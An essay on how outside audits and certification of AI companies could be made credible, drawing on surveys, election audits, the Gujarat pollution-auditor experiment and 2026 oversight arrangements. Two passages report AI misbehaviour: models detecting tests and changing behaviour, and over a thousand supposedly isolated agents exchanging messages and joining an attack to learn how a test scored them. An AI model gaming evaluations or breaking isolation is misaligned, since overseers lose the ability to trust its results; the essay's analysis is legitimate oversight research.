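The public would usually get a summary or an edited version of the auditor's report, while the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the full one. Publication alone could not replace an audit, because much of the evidence is confidential or hard to interpret. Readers of the summary would still have to trust the auditor, but the auditor should have less reason than the company to make the results look better than they are.

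### The case for certification

A certificate is simpler to use than an audit report, because it reduces a complicated check to a mark that buyers recognise. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that AI needs such marks because companies that invest heavily in safety cannot prove it to customers, regulators or investors.

The argument relies on the economist George Akerlof's account of the market for used cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are worth 10 to a buyer and half are worth 4, and buyers can't tell them apart. Buyers will pay no more than the average, 7. If owners of good cars want at least 8, they withdraw, and only the bad cars are left. In the same way, customers who cannot recognise a carefully tested AI model will not pay more for it, so its developer has less reason to pay for the tests.

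Disclosure may not solve this, because a company that describes its model's weaknesses gives useful information to competitors and to lawyers who want to sue it. Companies can avoid both problems by saying little. A certifier could examine the weaknesses in private and publish only its verdict. Investors might welcome the help. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital, in which 73 per cent thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, and people who say responsible practices are profitable may not be willing to fund them.

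Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to depend on what AI does in the world, including its benefits, rather than on laboratory scores. This would suit a tool that reads X-rays, because a certifier could count the tumours it missed. But nobody can count the biological attacks that a safeguard prevents, so its certifier would have to fall back on tests with the same limits as the company's own. Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves note that advanced models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, which would also make the certifier's job harder.

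### Whom people want to do the checking

The public wants some kind of outside check. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported independent standards. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, who chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative the pollsters offered. The institute favours caution about AI, so it had an interest in this result, but other pollsters have found much the same.

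People agree less about who should do the checking than about whether it is needed. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 US adults for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent rated the importance of having a responsible body monitor the most capable AI at 6 or higher, and 48 per cent rated it at 10. The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The most common single answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose another option picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

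The answers also varied with how much people cared about monitoring. For each extra point of importance people gave it, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23 per cent, and the odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9 per cent. The analysis controlled for age, income, sex and opinions about competition with China.

This survey is only indirect evidence about auditors, because operating a powerful AI model is a different job from inspecting the company that operates it. A respondent could want private firms to run the models and a strict public inspector to watch them. Sargent and colleagues chose the wording because they thought people would find it easier than an abstract question about governance. The survey still suggests that many people who want oversight have not decided who should provide it.

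Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, but only about 3 points more likely if it put the government in charge.

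That small average combines different preferences across countries. People in Britain, China, Germany and the United States preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. The proposals covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, not the testing of new models, and none included an independent auditor as a third choice. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that neither trust in technology companies nor trust in government predicted whether people thought AI needed regulation, so people seem to want rules even when they trust the companies or distrust the government.

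Opinion was divided again when American pollsters offered more choices. In a survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, Just Capital (2026) found that 18 per cent favoured oversight by an industry coalition, 11 per cent favoured an association of industry leaders answerable to Congress, and 20 per cent were not sure. Among people who used AI every day, 29 per cent chose the industry coalition. Research on AI certificates in marketing and social media found that consumers preferred nonprofit certifiers to commercial ones and approved of government most. By contrast, people in Anthropic's survey trusted the federal government less than half as often as they trusted independent experts. People may accept a government's certification of a consumer product while doubting its ability to decide how companies develop AI.

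In a survey experiment with 3,002 people, participants rewarded firms that had their AI audited, but they valued self-audits less than outside audits. This is reasonable, because a firm that audits itself has an obvious conflict of interest. There is also a conflict, though a less obvious one, when a company pays an outside firm to audit it.

### What makes an audit convincing

Researchers know more about how people react to election audits. After many American elections, officials recount a sample of ballots to check the result. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) used a sample of 2,000 Americans to test which features of these audits reassure people.

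In one experiment, some participants learned only that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race. Others also learned that audits had not changed the outcome, and some of these were told that one state had found a difference of 0.02 per cent or 1 per cent in its count. Learning only that audits had not changed the outcome did not raise confidence. Hearing either figure made people slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, and the gain was nearly the same for both (a Cohen's d of about 0.17 for 0.02 per cent and 0.16 for 1 per cent), although the second error was 50 times as large.

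In the other experiment, participants repeatedly chose which of two counties had the more reliable election. They cared most about whether the county had posted the audit's results publicly. They also preferred counties that had audited 10 per cent of the ballots instead of 1 per cent, and counties that had used an outside contractor instead of election officials. But the number of miscounted ballots the audit had found (0, 10 or 100) made no consistent difference. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that how officials conduct an audit matters more than what it finds, unless it uncovers exceptionally large errors. A later version, Loffredo, Jaffe and colleagues' *Trust in the Count*, also concludes that conduct matters more than findings.

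Voters can reasonably overlook a few miscounted ballots if an audit confirms the winner. AI safety has no equivalent single result to confirm. A filter that blocks 99.9 per cent of requests for help with a weapon may still let through the one that matters. People who judge AI audits the way they judge election audits may therefore forgive small errors that should worry them.

The features that reassured voters about election audits are easy to imitate. An AI company could hire an outside firm to run ten thousand easy tests on a model and post the results online. In an election, auditing more ballots gives better evidence because officials draw them at random from all the ballots. The company's tests would not be a random sample of the attacks the model will face, so all of them could miss the same weakness. The audit would still look open, independent and thorough to the public, who might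 trust the company more than it deserved.

Few people could tell a good check from a bad one. About half of the participants in the election study did not know how many states conduct audits, yet a large majority agreed that audits are effective at detecting errors. The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* describes an experiment with more than 6,000 Americans in which seeing a picture summarising a real audit raised confidence. In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski et al. (2023) surveyed 302 people and found that certification labels can raise trust in an AI system and willingness to use it, even when the stakes are high. A label could have this effect even if the check behind it was poor.

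People also judge auditors by their political associations, so a sound audit can fail to convince them. Republicans and independents in the election study trusted outside contractors more than Democrats did. Jaffe and colleagues link this to the aftermath of the 2020 election, when Republican politicians in Arizona and Wisconsin hired outsiders to review the vote and Democrats attacked the reviews as partisan. If one party's supporters came to see AI auditors as allies of the other party, even excellent audits might not reassure them.

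### When the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to go easy on it, because the company can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

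The best experimental evidence on this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required its most polluting plants to have an audit every year, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, in which they changed the rules for about half and left the rest under the old rules.

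Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not reward a favourable report. Other engineers then revisited some of the plants without warning the auditors and measured the pollution again. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many auditors reported readings just below the limit, which suggests that they made up the numbers.

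A clean report was therefore nearly useless as evidence that a plant met the limit. Of every 100 plants, 41 met the limit and 93 got a clean report. Even if all 41 were among those 93, a plant with a clean report had a 44 per cent chance of meeting the limit, compared with 41 per cent for plants overall.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. If false reports on particulates fell by that much, about 51 plants in 100 would get a clean report, and 41 of those reports would be correct. The share of clean reports that were correct would rise from 44 to 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the difference must have come from the rules rather than the auditors' skill.

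The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a small to moderate amount. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the state was most likely to punish. This suggests that honest reports improve conduct mainly when someone acts on them.

The experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat visits mattered most. It also concerned smoke, which a second engineer can measure again. Another team could repeat AI auditors' attacks on a filter, but could not as easily repeat an interview or re-create a decision that managers made months ago. Assigning auditors at random would also be harder, because few organisations have the skills to audit an advanced AI company. Auditors from public bodies may be more independent, but private ones may have more staff and adapt faster.

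Brundage and colleagues suggest some weaker protections. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, companies would accept standard terms that stop them shopping for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company. They also want other ways of paying auditors explored urgently, but the experiment in Gujarat suggests that changes to how auditors are paid and selected should come before the rest.

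### Audits as ritual

Changing who pays auditors will not help if they examine the wrong things. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made this objection in *The Audit Society* (1997), after two decades of increasing audits of British hospitals, universities and local councils. He argued that auditors often check an organisation's systems for controlling its work because there is too much of the work itself to judge, or it is too specialised. The organisation responds by producing the records, procedures and committees that auditors know how to check. This reassures people, even though the work may be no better than before.

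Power also noticed that when an audit misses a scandal, people rarely lose faith in auditing and usually demand more audits. His account interprets British institutions and doesn't measure how often audits fail, but later scandals fit it well. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. The inspectors announced their visits in advance, and the company hid the silicone before they arrived.

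An audit of an AI company could fail in the same way. An auditor might confirm that the company has a safety committee that met every month and had its minutes signed, even though the committee approved every model the sales department wanted to release. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and want auditors to choose their own methods and measures instead of checking the ones the company prefers. In Gujarat, the repeat visits kept auditors honest partly because the engineers measured the smoke instead of checking paperwork.

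### Checks on AI companies in 2026

Long-established checks differ in who controls them. The table compares five, which provide a standard for judging the newer checks on AI companies.

| Check | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker may see | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's pollution audits, old rules | The plant | The plant | Emissions and records | Nothing directly; the report goes to the regulator |
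| Gujarat's pollution audits, new rules | Nobody; assignment is random | A central fund | Emissions and records | Nothing directly; the report goes to the regulator |
| Accounts of a US listed company | The company's board | The company | Financial records and staff | A short opinion on the accounts |
| Inspections of a US nuclear power station | The nuclear regulator | Mostly the owner, through fees to the regulator | Daily operations | Inspection reports without sensitive security details |
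| Investigation of a US air accident | A federal safety board | Taxpayers | Wreckage, flight recorders, records and witnesses | A full report on the causes |

In August 2026, the research organisations METR and Redwood published reports on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI published its own report the same day. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, not to steal the answers.

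METR could not have counted those messages from public information, so its investigators must have seen records that OpenAI held. A federal air accident investigator can compel an airline to hand over documents, but METR has no legal power to demand records, so an AI company that disliked the likely findings could refuse to share them. METR has long declined money from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models and computing power. It therefore has less to lose than a hired auditor, but a company could still punish it by withdrawing access.

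The report is good evidence that METR did not simply protect OpenAI, because it disclosed how many agents were involved, and the number was embarrassing for the company. It is weaker evidence that nothing was missing, because readers cannot see what OpenAI did not hand over or what the investigators agreed to leave out. To judge that, readers would need to know the terms of access and whether OpenAI could remove anything before publication.

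Embedded evaluators are outsiders who would work inside a company, starting before anything had gone wrong. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. They could see near misses and abandoned tests, which seldom reach a system card. But the pledges are voluntary, so each company still decides whom to admit, what they see and how long they stay. The value of the arrangement will depend heavily on whether someone other than the company pays the evaluators and whether they can publish without its approval. A company can also welcome one outside checker and turn away another, as Anthropic did that month when it turned away the UK's AI Security Institute.

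Inspectors can be embedded in a company without the company controlling them, as they are at US nuclear power stations. The US regulator stations its own inspectors at each plant. The owner pays fees to the regulator but cannot choose or dismiss the inspectors. They must move on within seven years, because people who work alongside a company's staff may come to share the staff's views. After the 2008 financial crisis, an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they watched.

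The White House accord of 29 September has a wider scope but less force. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, which are the features Power thought organisations could most easily produce for show. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that chose a lenient auditor, restricted what the auditor saw or kept the report secret would risk bad publicity but no legal penalty. It also lacks the features that were most useful in Gujarat, random assignment and a penalty for companies that fail.

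Laws can set firmer terms, though they often leave the choice of checker to the company. The European Union's code of practice asks companies that sign it to choose independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when a company has searched and found nobody qualified. AB 1405, a California bill from 2025, would, as its sponsors drafted it, make AI auditors enrol in a public register before carrying out audits required by state law, and would let people report misconduct by an auditor. The register would help the public find out who the auditors are, but a company could still hire the most lenient one.

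The other bill, SB 813, originally let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI. A developer could choose its certifier, and certification would give it some protection if someone later sued it for harm. The attorney general could withdraw a bad certifier's licence, which would discourage the worst abuses. But certifiers would still compete for customers, and developers would have a strong reason to prefer lenient ones. Liability was the protection that worked best in the laboratory market for credence goods, and the bill would give up some of it in return for a certificate, so the public would gain only if the certifier were strict.
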